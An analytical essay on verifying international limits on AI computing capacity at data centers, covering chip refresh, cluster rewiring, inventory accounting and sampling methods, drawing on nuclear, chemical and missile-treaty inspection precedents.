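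A site can also add chips without increasing its power supply. NVIDIA offers software that finds power reserved for peaks and failures but seldom used, and lets more chips share it. The company lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site run this way, or 2.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, 25.5 megawatts would support about 10,200 new chips instead of 8,064.

A hardware change can also add memory without adding processing speed. NVIDIA's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. If the operator replaced 20,000 H100s with H200s, the total would stay at 100,000 H100-equivalents, but total memory would grow by about 15%.

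That extra memory can be useful. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) compares 64 H100s with 32 H200s, which have similar total memory but half the rated speed. The H100s trained models faster with simple settings, but the H200s matched or beat them with well-chosen settings, partly because fewer servers needed to exchange data. Under a limit on rated speed, the H200s would count as half as much capacity as the H100s, even though they did at least as much work in some of these tests.

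The experiment was small, and Scher and colleagues still consider operations per second the most relevant measure and memory less important. That seems right for the main limit, but a separate memory test, like the one in their definition of a covered cluster, would cover changes that a limit on operations per second would not.

### How rewiring can join separate clusters

Suppose the site's 100,000 H100s are in four groups of 25,000, with fast links inside each group and only slow ones between them. A large training job has to fit in one group. The operator then runs cables between the groups' main switches or, if optical switches already connect them, reconfigures those with a command. No chip arrives or leaves, but one job can now use all 100,000.

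The operator could finish the largest jobs sooner by using the four groups together. Both *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. If the chips reached 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, a single group would need 3.2 years for a run that size. The four groups together would need less than ten months, assuming no loss of efficiency. Few developers would wait three years for a model, so the slow links between groups would give some practical protection while they remained in place.

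Rewiring the four groups to work together does not change the site's yearly output of arithmetic, because they could already run four separate jobs. It therefore counts as growth only if the agreement limits how many chips can work together, as the revoked US rule did in effect. After the refresh to 130,000 H100-equivalents, each of four equal groups would run at about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, well below the rule's reporting threshold. If a fast enough network joined them, they would reach 1.3 × 10²⁰ and the operator would have to report them.

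Under the covered chip cluster definition, chips in the same place belong to one set however the operator connects them, so inspectors would not have to trace cables inside a building to apply it. A link between buildings, however, can create a covered cluster. Two offices in different cities, each with 16 H100s, have no covered cluster. If their owner connects them with a 100-gigabit link, the chips become one cluster of 32, and the draft requires both groups of chips to be in declared facilities.

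Some proposals would limit how chips are connected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text that users exchange with a finished model, but not the much larger flow of data needed for training across groups. The 100,000-chip site would become about 780 such groups. Connecting two groups with one unauthorized cable could violate this rule, even though adding a pallet of new chips might not.

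The weakness is that training across slow links is improving. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents. These models are small by the standards of leading AI companies. Still, Ansari found no published analysis of how slow a link must be to prevent the largest training runs without blocking legitimate scientific computing.

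Small clusters that are individually legal might train a dangerous model together, and *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as one response. Many methods of training over slow links keep a full copy of the model in each cluster, and a cluster with too little memory could not hold one. A limit on chips per job might add some protection to a cap on total capacity, but relying on it alone would be risky.

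### Rules for refresh

An agreement that froze equipment would be very expensive for operators. NVIDIA cites benchmark results from April 2026 in which an H100 produced a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for about $0.09, and its successor, the B200, did so for about $0.02. The two tests used different software, so the chips may not account for the whole difference, but an operator limited to H100s would struggle to compete with one that had newer hardware. A workable agreement probably has to let operators replace old hardware and limit how much capacity the replacements add.

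The simplest rule is a cap on total capacity. If the 100,000-chip site had a cap of 130,000 H100-equivalents, the operator could make any changes that kept the site below that figure. Yearly one-for-one replacements with chips 2.5 times as fast would bring the site to the cap in one year, and equal-power replacements with Rubin GPUs, counted at 16 bits, would do so in two to three years. After that, the operator could add new capacity only by removing old capacity.

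Inspectors would benefit too, because they would need only a reliable total and would not have to judge the purpose of each swap. An error of a few hundred chips would matter only when the site was close to the cap. But a site below the cap could expand suddenly and legally, which could alarm the other parties.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, cited by Scher and colleagues, is a precedent for limiting size as well as numbers. It limited warships by displacement, roughly their weight. The parties gave each other inventories of their largest warships with the tonnage of each and agreed to notify one another when they replaced one. Counting chips in H100-equivalents would follow the same logic. However, warships took years to build, so a navy had far fewer replacements to report than a data center would.

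A stricter rule would require the operator to retire as much capacity as it adds. An operator that retired 20,000 H100s could install 8,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast. It could install only 4,945 Rubin GPUs if the agreement counted 16-bit operations, or 2,261 if it counted 8-bit operations.

The operator would still benefit from the refresh, because the 4,945 Rubin GPUs would provide the same capacity as the equipment they replace with almost 40% less power, about 15.6 megawatts. But it would lose the extra 12,600 H100-equivalents that the freed power could have supported. At the $2.75 an hour that Zeoli reports for renting an H100, those would bring in about $300 million a year before costs, if rented all the time. The operator might also lose the resale value of the old chips, since "retired" would have to mean destroyed or moved to a site where they count against another limit.

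This rule needs some flexibility over timing, because operators usually want to test new chips before they switch off the old ones. If the operator replaced 2,000 H100s at a time, the overlap would put the site about 2,000 H100-equivalents, or 2%, above its permitted level during each handover. A duty to retire old chips would also lock in existing differences between countries, because each would stay at the capacity it had when the agreement began. Countries that are behind would have good reason to refuse.

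The last option is an agreed growth allowance, which lets capacity rise by a fixed percentage each year. This is the easiest rule for operators to work under, provided the percentage is high enough. Suppose the site replaced all its H100s with Rubin GPUs over five years without using more power. Measured at 16-bit precision, its capacity would reach about 163,000 H100-equivalents, which an allowance of 10% a year would almost cover. Measured at 8-bit precision, its capacity would reach about 357,000 H100-equivalents, which would require an allowance of 29% a year.

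Both percentages assume that chips stop improving after Rubin, so a real allowance would have to be higher to permit the same refresh. Even a 29% allowance would be a severe restriction compared with the market. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This figure covers sales rather than installed chips, but it suggests how much expansion companies would have to give up.

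An allowance also permits some of the growth that the agreement is meant to prevent. At 29% a year, capacity would grow almost thirteenfold in ten years. A cap on total H100-equivalents seems better, with some room above current levels if operators need time to adjust. It would need an official list that assigns one value to each chip model. Otherwise, an operator and an inspector who rated chips in different number formats could agree on every serial number and still disagree about whether the site was over its limit.

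## How do inspectors handle nuclear, chemical and missile plants that change all the time?

A reactor that opens once every 18 months is one of the easier nuclear sites to inspect. Some reactors take in new fuel while they run. Fuel factories receive uranium and ship finished assemblies every week, chemical companies make several products in the same vessels, and missile plants send out new missiles while armies retire old ones. Inspectors have worked at all of these places, so verification has dealt with routine change before, although no earlier regime has had to track as many separate objects as a large data center contains.

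### Fuel factories and the mailbox

A fuel fabrication plant makes the assemblies that go into reactors. Uranium usually arrives as uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders. Workers convert it to oxide powder, press the powder into pellets, load the pellets into rods and bundle the rods into assemblies. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) explains that the material entering and leaving during an accounting period often exceeds the amount being processed at any one time. Some uranium also ends up as scrap or sticks to the inside of the equipment, where it is hard to measure.

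Inspectors take a full inventory at a nuclear fuel plant about once a year. That count alone would miss most of the uranium, because uranium that arrived in March could leave as finished fuel in May without an inspector ever seeing it. Adding visits on fixed dates would help only a little, since the operator would know which weeks no inspector would come.

The IAEA handles constant change with short-notice random inspections. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) gives three conditions under which a check of a few items can support a conclusion about all of them. Every item must have a chance of selection. The operator must declare what each item contains before knowing which ones inspectors will check, and must not alter an item between its selection and the check.

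The operator makes the advance declaration through a "mailbox", a secure computer or equivalent where the operator enters each change and cannot edit it afterwards. Inspectors arrive without warning, open the mailbox and compare its contents with the plant. An operator who wants to cheat has to enter a false figure before finding out whether anyone will check it.

Fishbone and colleagues tried this in 1993 at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina. The mailbox was a desktop computer sealed with its keyboard inside an aluminum box. Staff could submit data on floppy disks through a slot but could not type on the machine. Staff reported four kinds of event. A "birth" meant that a cylinder had arrived or an assembly had been completed, and a "death" meant that a cylinder had been connected to the process or an assembly had been packed. The other two were shipments and corrections to the accounts.

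Over six months, the mailbox recorded about 2,700 transactions involving roughly 1,000 assemblies, or about 15 transactions a day. For assemblies made after February, about 80% of entries came one day after the event. Another 15% came three days after, because nobody submitted data at weekends.

IAEA inspectors made eight unannounced visits. On average, the mailbox listed 160 assemblies in stock, about 24 of which were still within their planned holding period. At each visit, the inspectors checked the tags on these 24 and measured the radiation from about five. Over the whole test, they measured about 40 assemblies out of a production run of about 1,000.

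The records did not match the plant perfectly. Fishbone and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to the movement of items during the inspections, limits in the inspectors' software, items that nobody could reach, and errors in the data. Inspectors resolved them by checking original documents and talking to staff. Nobody suspected Westinghouse of hiding uranium, so these discrepancies give a fair idea of what inspectors can expect from an honest operator in a busy plant. Inspectors needed about three hours after arrival just to identify the assemblies they wanted to verify.

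The holding period worked less well. Westinghouse was supposed to keep each finished assembly available for seven days until June and for four days in July and August, but about 20% of the packed assemblies stayed four days or fewer and about 40% stayed seven or fewer, because the plant needed to keep working. An assembly that leaves early is less likely to be there when an inspector comes, which weakens the first of the three conditions. I expect commercial data centers to face the same pressure to keep running.

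The IAEA adopted the method anyway. It became routine at one Japanese fuel plant in January 1998, and by 2017 the IAEA described it as typical for plants that handle natural or low-enriched uranium. Operators there normally report receipts and shipments on the day they happen and hold new material for an agreed minimum time before using it. Inspectors also match each shipper's records against the receiver's, so an operator who wants to hide a delivery needs the supplier to leave it out too.

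### Enrichment plants and the two-hour rule

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope uranium-235 for most reactors, so enrichment plants raise its share. They usually use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each separate the isotopes only slightly, so operators pipe many of them together into groups called cascades. A plant that makes reactor fuel typically stops at about 5% uranium-235, but the same machines, connected differently, could produce material for a bomb. Inspectors therefore have to watch the layout as well as the quantities, much as they would at a data center where rewiring can join separate clusters.

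Operators were reluctant to let inspectors near the centrifuges, whose design is secret. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the compromise that governments and inspectorates reached in 1983. Operators agreed to admit inspectors to the cascade halls within two hours of a request, including on unannounced visits. For plants up to a certain size, the parties expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them.

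Inside, inspectors look for pipes, valves and connections that do not fit the declared design. Two hours leaves little time to cut out and replace pipework but may be long enough to disconnect a cylinder, so Boyer and colleagues wanted cameras at the stations where cylinders feed the cascades.

The 1983 compromise also did not prevent an operator from bringing in undeclared uranium, enriching it to an ordinary level and taking it away. The pipes would look normal, and the accounts of declared material would balance. In 2006, according to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA still had no specific measure against this. They proposed that operators record each cylinder's number, weight and station in a mailbox almost as soon as they connect it. Inspectors would then arrive at random and look for unlisted cylinders.

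The chance of catching a cheat depends on how long the undeclared cylinders stay connected. Boyer and colleagues calculate it as

P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r

where T is the number of days on which undeclared cylinders are present, T₀ the number of days on which the operator might dare to use them, and r the number of random visits. In their example, an operator secretly uses 20% of a plant's capacity and needs 19 days to make a significant quantity, which for low-enriched uranium means 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Leaving out a two-week annual inventory, T₀ is 351 days. Each visit then has a 5.4% chance of falling on one of the 19 days, and 13 visits give a total chance of just over 50%.

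That meets the IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium, but nearly half of such attempts would still succeed. By the same formula, a 90% chance of detection would take 42 visits. A more cautious cheat who used only 10% of the plant's capacity would be easier to catch, because the attempt would take 37 days and seven visits would be enough for a 50% chance of detection.

Inspectors can make fewer visits if plants hold declared cylinders for longer. Boyer and colleagues worked out four combinations of visits and holding time that each give about a 50% chance of detection.

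| Random visits a year | Days the operator must hold each cylinder |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

Multiplying the two columns gives between 192 and 200 in every row, so halving the number of visits roughly doubles the wait. Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 visits a year would suit both sides, because operators would not tolerate a month's delay and the IAEA could not afford constant travel.

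### Reprocessing plants and laser scans

Material accounting is weakest at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel in acid and separate the plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of MIT, who found that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plants of this kind. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a first bomb.

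Inspectors partly compensate by checking the plant itself, since an operator who wanted to remove plutonium might need to add a pipe. A large reprocessing plant has too much pipework for anyone to remember or compare with drawings by eye, so the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed a laser scanning system, which the IAEA has used at the Rokkasho plant in Japan.

The scanner stands in a room and measures the distance to millions of points on the surfaces around it. Inspectors later scan the room again. Software lines up the two scans and marks every place where a surface has moved by more than a chosen distance. An inspector then has to look at the marked places and find out what happened.

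A small distance threshold catches thin pipes but also flags sagging cables and errors in aligning the scans, which adds follow-up work. A large threshold produces fewer false alarms but may miss a narrow tube. Scanners also cannot record what is behind an object, so a pipe hidden by another pipe in both scans appears in neither.

Laser scanning suits rooms that people seldom enter, such as the shielded cells used for reprocessing. In a server hall, technicians open doors, move carts and replace cables all day, and a scan would flag each of these changes. It could also miss faster chips installed in the same metal cases. Scans could still help inspectors check walls, cooling pipes and power equipment.

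### Chemical plants that switch products

Many chemical plants are built to switch between products. A company may use the same reactor vessels to make a pesticide in spring and a dye ingredient in autumn, cleaning and reconnecting them in between. Some of the equipment could also make ingredients for chemical weapons, so a record of tanks and pipes would not show what the plant is used for.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with changing plants by focusing on chemicals. It sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks but can also be made into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene. States declare the relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical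 Weapons, which sends inspectors.

| What the state reports | When |
|---|---|
| A planned change to a declared Schedule 1 facility | At least 180 days before the change |
| Planned Schedule 2 and 3 activities for the coming year | At least 60 days before the year begins |
| A Schedule 2 or 3 activity planned after that declaration | At least 5 days before it begins |
| What Schedule 2 and 3 plants did during the year | Within 90 days after the year ends |

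The five-day rule is the most useful precedent for a data center. It lets companies change their plans after sending in the annual forecast, but requires them to report the new activity before it starts. The 180-day rule would be unworkable for server repairs but might suit a new building.

The convention also exempts plants from declaration below a threshold, which is one tonne a year for most Schedule 2 chemicals and 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 chemicals. For plants that make ordinary organic chemicals outside the schedules, governments report total production only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a company can switch from one unlisted product to another without telling anyone.

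Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before arriving at a Schedule 2 chemical site and 120 hours before a Schedule 3 site. They compare the plant's records and equipment with its declaration, and may take samples to check that it has not been making Schedule 1 chemicals. A sample can reveal traces of an earlier product even after workers have cleaned the vessel. Computing leaves no comparable residue on a chip, so inspectors who arrived two days after a forbidden training run would have to rely on records. The delay matters less for a limit on capacity, because 20,000 extra chips are harder to remove in 48 hours.

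### Missiles with serial numbers

The treaties that limited American and Russian long-range missiles come closer to a register of individual objects. START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, required unique identifiers on mobile land-based missiles, which are easy to hide. Its successor, New START, required them on every land-based and submarine-launched missile it covered, and on heavy bombers. Each missile and bomber had its own code of letters and numbers, which inspectors could read during a visit and look up in a shared database.

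The two governments exchanged the full database every six months and notified each other of changes in between. They had to report most changes, such as the transfer of a missile from one base to another, within five days. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. Inspectors checked up to 18 times a year whether selected bases matched the latest data. An inspector at a missile base therefore compared it with a baseline that was a few days old, even if the last full exchange had taken place months earlier.

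By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in 12 years, or about 2,100 a year. The system then broke down for political reasons. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States stopped sending most of its notifications that June, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

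Notifications depend on the owner's honesty until someone checks them, and new missiles are the hardest to check because no earlier record of them exists. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 dealt with this by placing inspectors at the gate of the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. The Soviet Union assembled both the banned SS-20 and the permitted, longer-range SS-25 there, and the first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside.

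From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the plant around the clock. They could stop and measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. They could look inside a missile's launch canister up to eight times a year, and from 1990 they used a large X-ray machine to examine canisters without opening them. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, but Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I until December 2009.

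The inspectors counted the missiles that left the factory and did not need to know what happened inside. They could ignore most of the traffic because it was too small to carry a missile. In New START, the parties decided they could do without permanent monitoring and relied on identifiers and the 48-hour notices instead.

### Iran since June 2025

A baseline goes out of date when the reports and visits that keep it current stop, as happened in Iran. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iran's declared uranium. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, the United States joined in on June 22, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched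 to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that more enriched uranium, and the rest was an estimate.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, so the record was overdue for a check by late July. By early September, Iran had sent no accounting reports or updated design questionnaires for any facility since the attacks. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn, including four facilities in Tehran, but not to the bombed ones. In November the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium at the bombed sites.

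That same month, Iran ended an agreement on resuming inspections, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, the IAEA could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. Its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges was even older, because inspectors had not had access to the manufacturing workshops since February 2021.

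Inspectors never had a baseline for the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. They planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had also stopped giving the agency the early notice of new facilities that lets inspectors visit long before a plant is ready to run.

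The exception is the Bushehr power reactor. Inspectors visited it in June 2026 and examined updated design questionnaires for all three units at the site. They returned on September 12–15, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that, as of November 19, these were the only inspections in the latest quarter. The agency therefore has a current record of a reactor that runs on Russian fuel, but no current record of the material that worries it most.

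Iran blames the interruption in inspections on the attacks and the threat of more, and argues that information from inspections could help the United States choose targets. The American, British, French and German governments accuse Iran of stonewalling and point out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to inspectors returning. Meanwhile, the old figures are becoming less useful. They still give a rough idea of how much uranium Iran could have, because the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be operating at the time.

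A data center's record would go out of date faster, because new chips come from outside and nothing on the site limits how many could arrive. The Iranian gap had lasted 17 months by mid-November 2026. In that time, routine replacement with chips 2.5 times as fast would raise the 100,000-chip site's capacity to about 142,500 H100-equivalents, assuming each chip is used for five years.

### What carries over to data centers

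AI chips are more like fuel assemblies than uranium powder, so an inventory of them should balance exactly, apart from late entries and mistakes. The Westinghouse test suggests there would be some of both.

A data center has far more items to track, however. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the example site has 100,000 chips. Missiles also last longer. The United States still relies on Minuteman III missiles, which it first deployed in 1970, whereas a five-year-old chip may be due for replacement. With a five-year life and Delta's failure rate, the site would replace about 20,450 chips a year. If each replacement needed its own notification, one data center would generate almost ten times as many notifications a year as the United States and Russia together sent under New START.

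The site would report about 56 replacements a day, compared with 15 transactions at Westinghouse in 1993. That is a small amount of data for computers, and the site's inventory software could probably produce the list automatically. Sending people to check the replacements is harder. Random selection helps because inspectors need to examine only a sample, provided the operator has committed to the full list beforehand. Of all the precedents, the mailbox looks the most promising for data centers.

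A holding period would also work in data centers. If the operator kept every removed chip for 14 days, about 780 would be waiting at any time, which would fill a storeroom but not disrupt the site. Holding new chips before installation would cost more. Zeoli reports that an H100 rents for $2.75 an hour, so two idle weeks would cost up to $924 a chip, and presumably more for newer chips. Operators would have a strong reason to install new chips early, just as Westinghouse packed assemblies ahead of schedule.

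Other inspection methods are less suited to data centers. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile, but an AI chip fits in a backpack, so guards at a data center would have to check much more of the traffic. Two hours' notice works at an enrichment plant because pipes take time to replace, but a data center operator with optical switches could restore the declared network in seconds, before inspectors reached the equipment. Inspectors would need a protected log of the switch settings to find out how the chips had been connected the day before.

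Serial numbers alone are also weaker evidence than the identifiers on fuel assemblies, because inspectors can't expose a dummy chip by measuring its radiation, as they can with a dummy fuel assembly. An operator could move a label to a slower chip, and an inspector who only read labels would not detect the swap.

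## How can two inventories be compared so that growth stands out from routine change?

An inspector who returns to the 100,000-chip site after 90 days and compares its serial numbers with the old baseline will find more than 10,000 differences. Nearly all will come from repairs and upgrades the operator has already reported. The inspector needs a list of what the site should contain now, given everything the operator has reported since the last visit.

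### A running account

Nuclear inspectors use the book inventory for this purpose. For AI chips, the calculation would be

expected inventory = opening inventory + reported arrivals − reported removals

The unexplained difference is the gap between this figure and the observed inventory after inspectors have counted late reports. The observed inventory then becomes the opening inventory for the next period, so nobody has to trace a chip back through years of records.

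The first opening inventory is the baseline that inspectors verified at the site. Export records could not replace that count because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, US export records show cumulative shipments, not what a site has now. If a company imported 20,000 chips a year for eight years and scrapped 60,000 of them, the records would still add up to 160,000.

The account should list chips by serial number, because a count alone can miss replacements. If an operator secretly replaces 60 H100s with 60 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, the total stays the same, but the serial numbers show 60 missing chips and 60 unexpected ones. Inspectors should therefore record gains and losses separately instead of subtracting one from the other. A second version of the account, in H100-equivalents, shows how much computing power the swap adds, which is about 183 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision.

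### One 90-day period

The table gives a hypothetical example of a site that starts with 100,000 H100s, which fail at Delta's rate and have a five-year service life. The operator replaces failed chips with other H100s and retired ones with chips 2.5 times as fast.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reported removals, failed H100s | −111 | −111 |
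| Reported removals, retired H100s | −4,931 | −4,931 |
| Reported arrivals, replacement H100s | +111 | +111 |
| Reported arrivals, faster chips | +4,931 | +12,328 |
| Expected inventory | 100,000 | 107,397 |
| Observed inventory | 100,240 | 107,997 |
| Difference | +240 | +600 |
| Deliveries still being booked in | 180 | 450 |
| Unexplained difference | +60 | +150 |

The two lists share 94,958 serial numbers. The later list has 5,282 new numbers and is missing 5,042 old ones. Every missing number matches a reported removal, and 5,042 of the new numbers match reported arrivals, which leaves 240 extra chips. The operator shows that 180 of these came in deliveries that its staff had not finished entering on the day of the count. The remaining 60, all of the faster model, need investigation.

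Matching has reduced 10,324 differences to 60, few enough for inspectors to examine every one. They can find each chip, ask how it got there, and compare the operator's shipping papers with the supplier's.

The reported refresh added 7,397 H100-equivalents, about 49 times the computing capacity of the 60 unexplained chips. If the site had a cap of 105,000 H100-equivalents, the refresh would have broken the agreement even if every serial number had matched. The unexplained chips matter mainly as possible evidence of an undeclared supply route.

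Comparing two lists also misses chips that were both installed and removed between the counts. At Delta's failure rate, about three of the new chips would have failed before the second count, which the example leaves out. A dishonest operator could bring in several thousand chips for a two-month job and remove them before the second count. The running account would include those chips only if the operator reported them, so inspectors would still need to visit on some random dates during the period.

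### Innocent differences and measurement error

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often a large AI data center's records disagree with what is in its racks, so the 180 and the 60 are guesses. The disagreements probably have the same causes as those in other kinds of inventory.

Many differences would arise because the two lists have different cut-off dates. The example site receives about 59 chips a day on average, so 180 chips is roughly three days of deliveries. Weekends also caused delays of roughly three days at the Westinghouse fuel plant. Inspectors can avoid some of this confusion by using the same cut-off time for both lists, such as midnight before the visit, and asking the operator to log every change made during the count.

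Chips in transit cause a similar problem. If one site has recorded a chip as shipped and the next has not yet recorded it as received, the chip temporarily disappears from the country's total. The IAEA finds such gaps in nuclear material records by matching shippers' records with receivers'. Twice a year, it sends states the results and asks for any missing information.

Repairs can bring old serial numbers back into an inventory. A server may spend weeks with the vendor and return with a refurbished chip that the site last recorded in another rack or has never recorded.

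A scanning error creates two differences between the inventories, because the true number seems to be missing and an unknown one appears. If one reading in 10,000 is wrong, a full count of the site produces about ten such pairs. Software can find most of them by looking for two numbers that differ by one character and belong to the same rack position.

The IAEA would record the 240 extra chips as material unaccounted for (MUF) of −240, because MUF counts losses as positive. Nuclear inspectors worry mostly about losses, while an inspector enforcing a cap on computing capacity worries mostly about gains.

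A difference of 60 chips at the example site would be proportionally smaller than the measurement error at some nuclear plants. The agency expects an uncertainty of 0.2% in an enrichment plant's accounts, which would equal 200 chips at the example site.

Repeated measurements don't always help. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) modeled a large reprocessing plant that closed its accounts every five working days. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, was 4 kilograms of plutonium for a single balance but 154 kilograms over 60 balances, because a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error every time. Recalibrating the instruments after every balance would have reduced the 60-balance figure to about 21 kilograms.

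An advantage of counting chips is that serial numbers need no calibration, but a data center can still make the same mistake repeatedly. If its database lists an eight-chip server model as having seven chips, every delivery of that model will create unexplained gains.

A nuclear operator can remove material, keep honest records and hope the loss looks like measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF, or "material unaccounted for". The agency also watches for "MUF tuners", which are entries such as discarded waste that an operator can adjust to get the balance it wants if nobody checks them.

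An operator might explain any surplus of chips as deliveries still being booked in, then find a new excuse at the next visit. Inspectors should therefore ask for delivery papers dated before the count and confirm that the same 180 serial numbers appear as reported arrivals in the next period.

### Sampling from the list

One person reading 100,000 labels at one a minute would need about 1,670 hours. In practice, the operator's own software would probably produce the list of observed chips, and a dishonest operator could falsify it. Inspectors would have to check the list against the racks, but they could do so with a random sample.

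The IAEA's basic formula for the size of the sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

where N is the number of entries on the list, D the number of false entries that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β the chance of missing all of them that inspectors are willing to accept. If 1% of 100,000 entries are false, D is 1,000. With β set at 5%, the formula gives a sample of 300. Checking 300 entries at random will therefore find at least one false entry with about 95% probability.

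Small numbers of false entries are much harder to detect. For the same probability of detection, inspectors need to check 2,952 entries if only 100 are false and 4,871 if 60 are false.

The agency chooses D by dividing the amount of material it wants to detect by the amount in each item. For a data center, the parties might want to detect 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents. Suppose the operator hides them by listing faster chips as H100s. If the real chips are 2.5 times as fast, each false entry hides 1.5 H100-equivalents, so the operator needs 667 false entries and inspectors must sample 449 entries. A Rubin GPU listed as an H100 hides about three H100-equivalents, so the operator needs only 329 false entries and the sample grows to 907. As chips improve, inspectors will have to check more entries to detect the same amount of hidden compute.

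These figures assume that inspectors recognize every false entry they check. If they miss a forged label half the time, the probability of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%, and they would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

Inspectors should also choose chips individually instead of checking whole racks, because an operator could put the false entries in a few racks. If 1,000 false entries filled 14 of the site's roughly 1,390 racks, a random choice of five racks would include at least one of those 14 only about 5% of the time, even if inspectors checked all 360 chips in the five racks. Choosing 300 chips one by one keeps the probability of finding at least one false entry at 95% however the operator arranges them. This takes longer, because inspectors would have to walk to about 270 different racks.

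Several hundred false entries could easily remain in the list even if a sample contains no errors. A single error doesn't prove cheating, because if honest mistakes affect 0.5% of entries, a sample of 300 will include at least one about 78% of the time. When inspectors find a false entry, they need to establish what kind of mistake it is and then draw a further sample, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Sampling from the floor

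Checking the entries on a list cannot lead inspectors to chips that the list omits. Suppose an operator lists 100,000 chips and leaves out another 1,000. Inspectors could find every listed chip in its place and still not know about the other 1,000.

Inspectors therefore also have to sample in the opposite direction, from chip positions to the list. They number every position on the verified floor plan that could hold a chip and choose some at random. They then visit each one and check the serial number of any chip there against the list. They must include positions that the operator has declared empty, because those are good places to hide unlisted chips. Storerooms need numbered positions too, or an operator could keep extra chips among the spares.

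The same formula works for positions. If the site has 125,000 positions and 1,000 of them contain unlisted chips, 374 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This result depends on design verification, because inspectors cannot choose a position in a room that the floor plan does not show.

Neither sample is likely to detect a discrepancy in a small number of chips. If the 60 unexplained chips in the example had been missing from the list, 374 floor checks would have had only a 16% chance of finding at least one.

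### Adding up small gains

An operator who installs 30 unreported chips a month gains 360 in a year without causing a large difference in any single month. If innocent errors at the site have a standard deviation of 20 chips a month, the unexplained gain in any one of those months might be 50 chips, 10, or none.

Inspectors could raise an alarm whenever one month's gain exceeds three standard deviations, or 60 chips. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest site would cause a false alarm about once every 740 months. But the dishonest operator would exceed 60 chips in only 6.7% of months. The alarm would take 15 months on average, by which time the operator would have hidden 450 chips.

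A cumulative-sum test is faster because it also uses the evidence from earlier months. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and it became a common tool for quality control in factories. In the early 1980s, researchers proposed it for near-real-time accountancy, in which a nuclear plant shares data on each item almost as soon as anything changes. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared it with other tests by how long each took to detect a loss. With near-real-time accountancy, the inspectorate can close the accounts often instead of waiting for the yearly inventory, and Nakahara notes that it can do so without cleaning out the plant's equipment. A data center could likewise close its accounts every month without switching anything off.

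Each month, inspectors calculate

new sum = old sum + this month's unexplained gain − allowance

If the sum is negative, inspectors set it to zero. They raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen level. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half the gain inspectors want to catch. For a gain of 30 chips a month, that is 15. At an honest site, the unexplained gain averages zero, so subtracting 15 each month keeps pulling the sum back toward zero.

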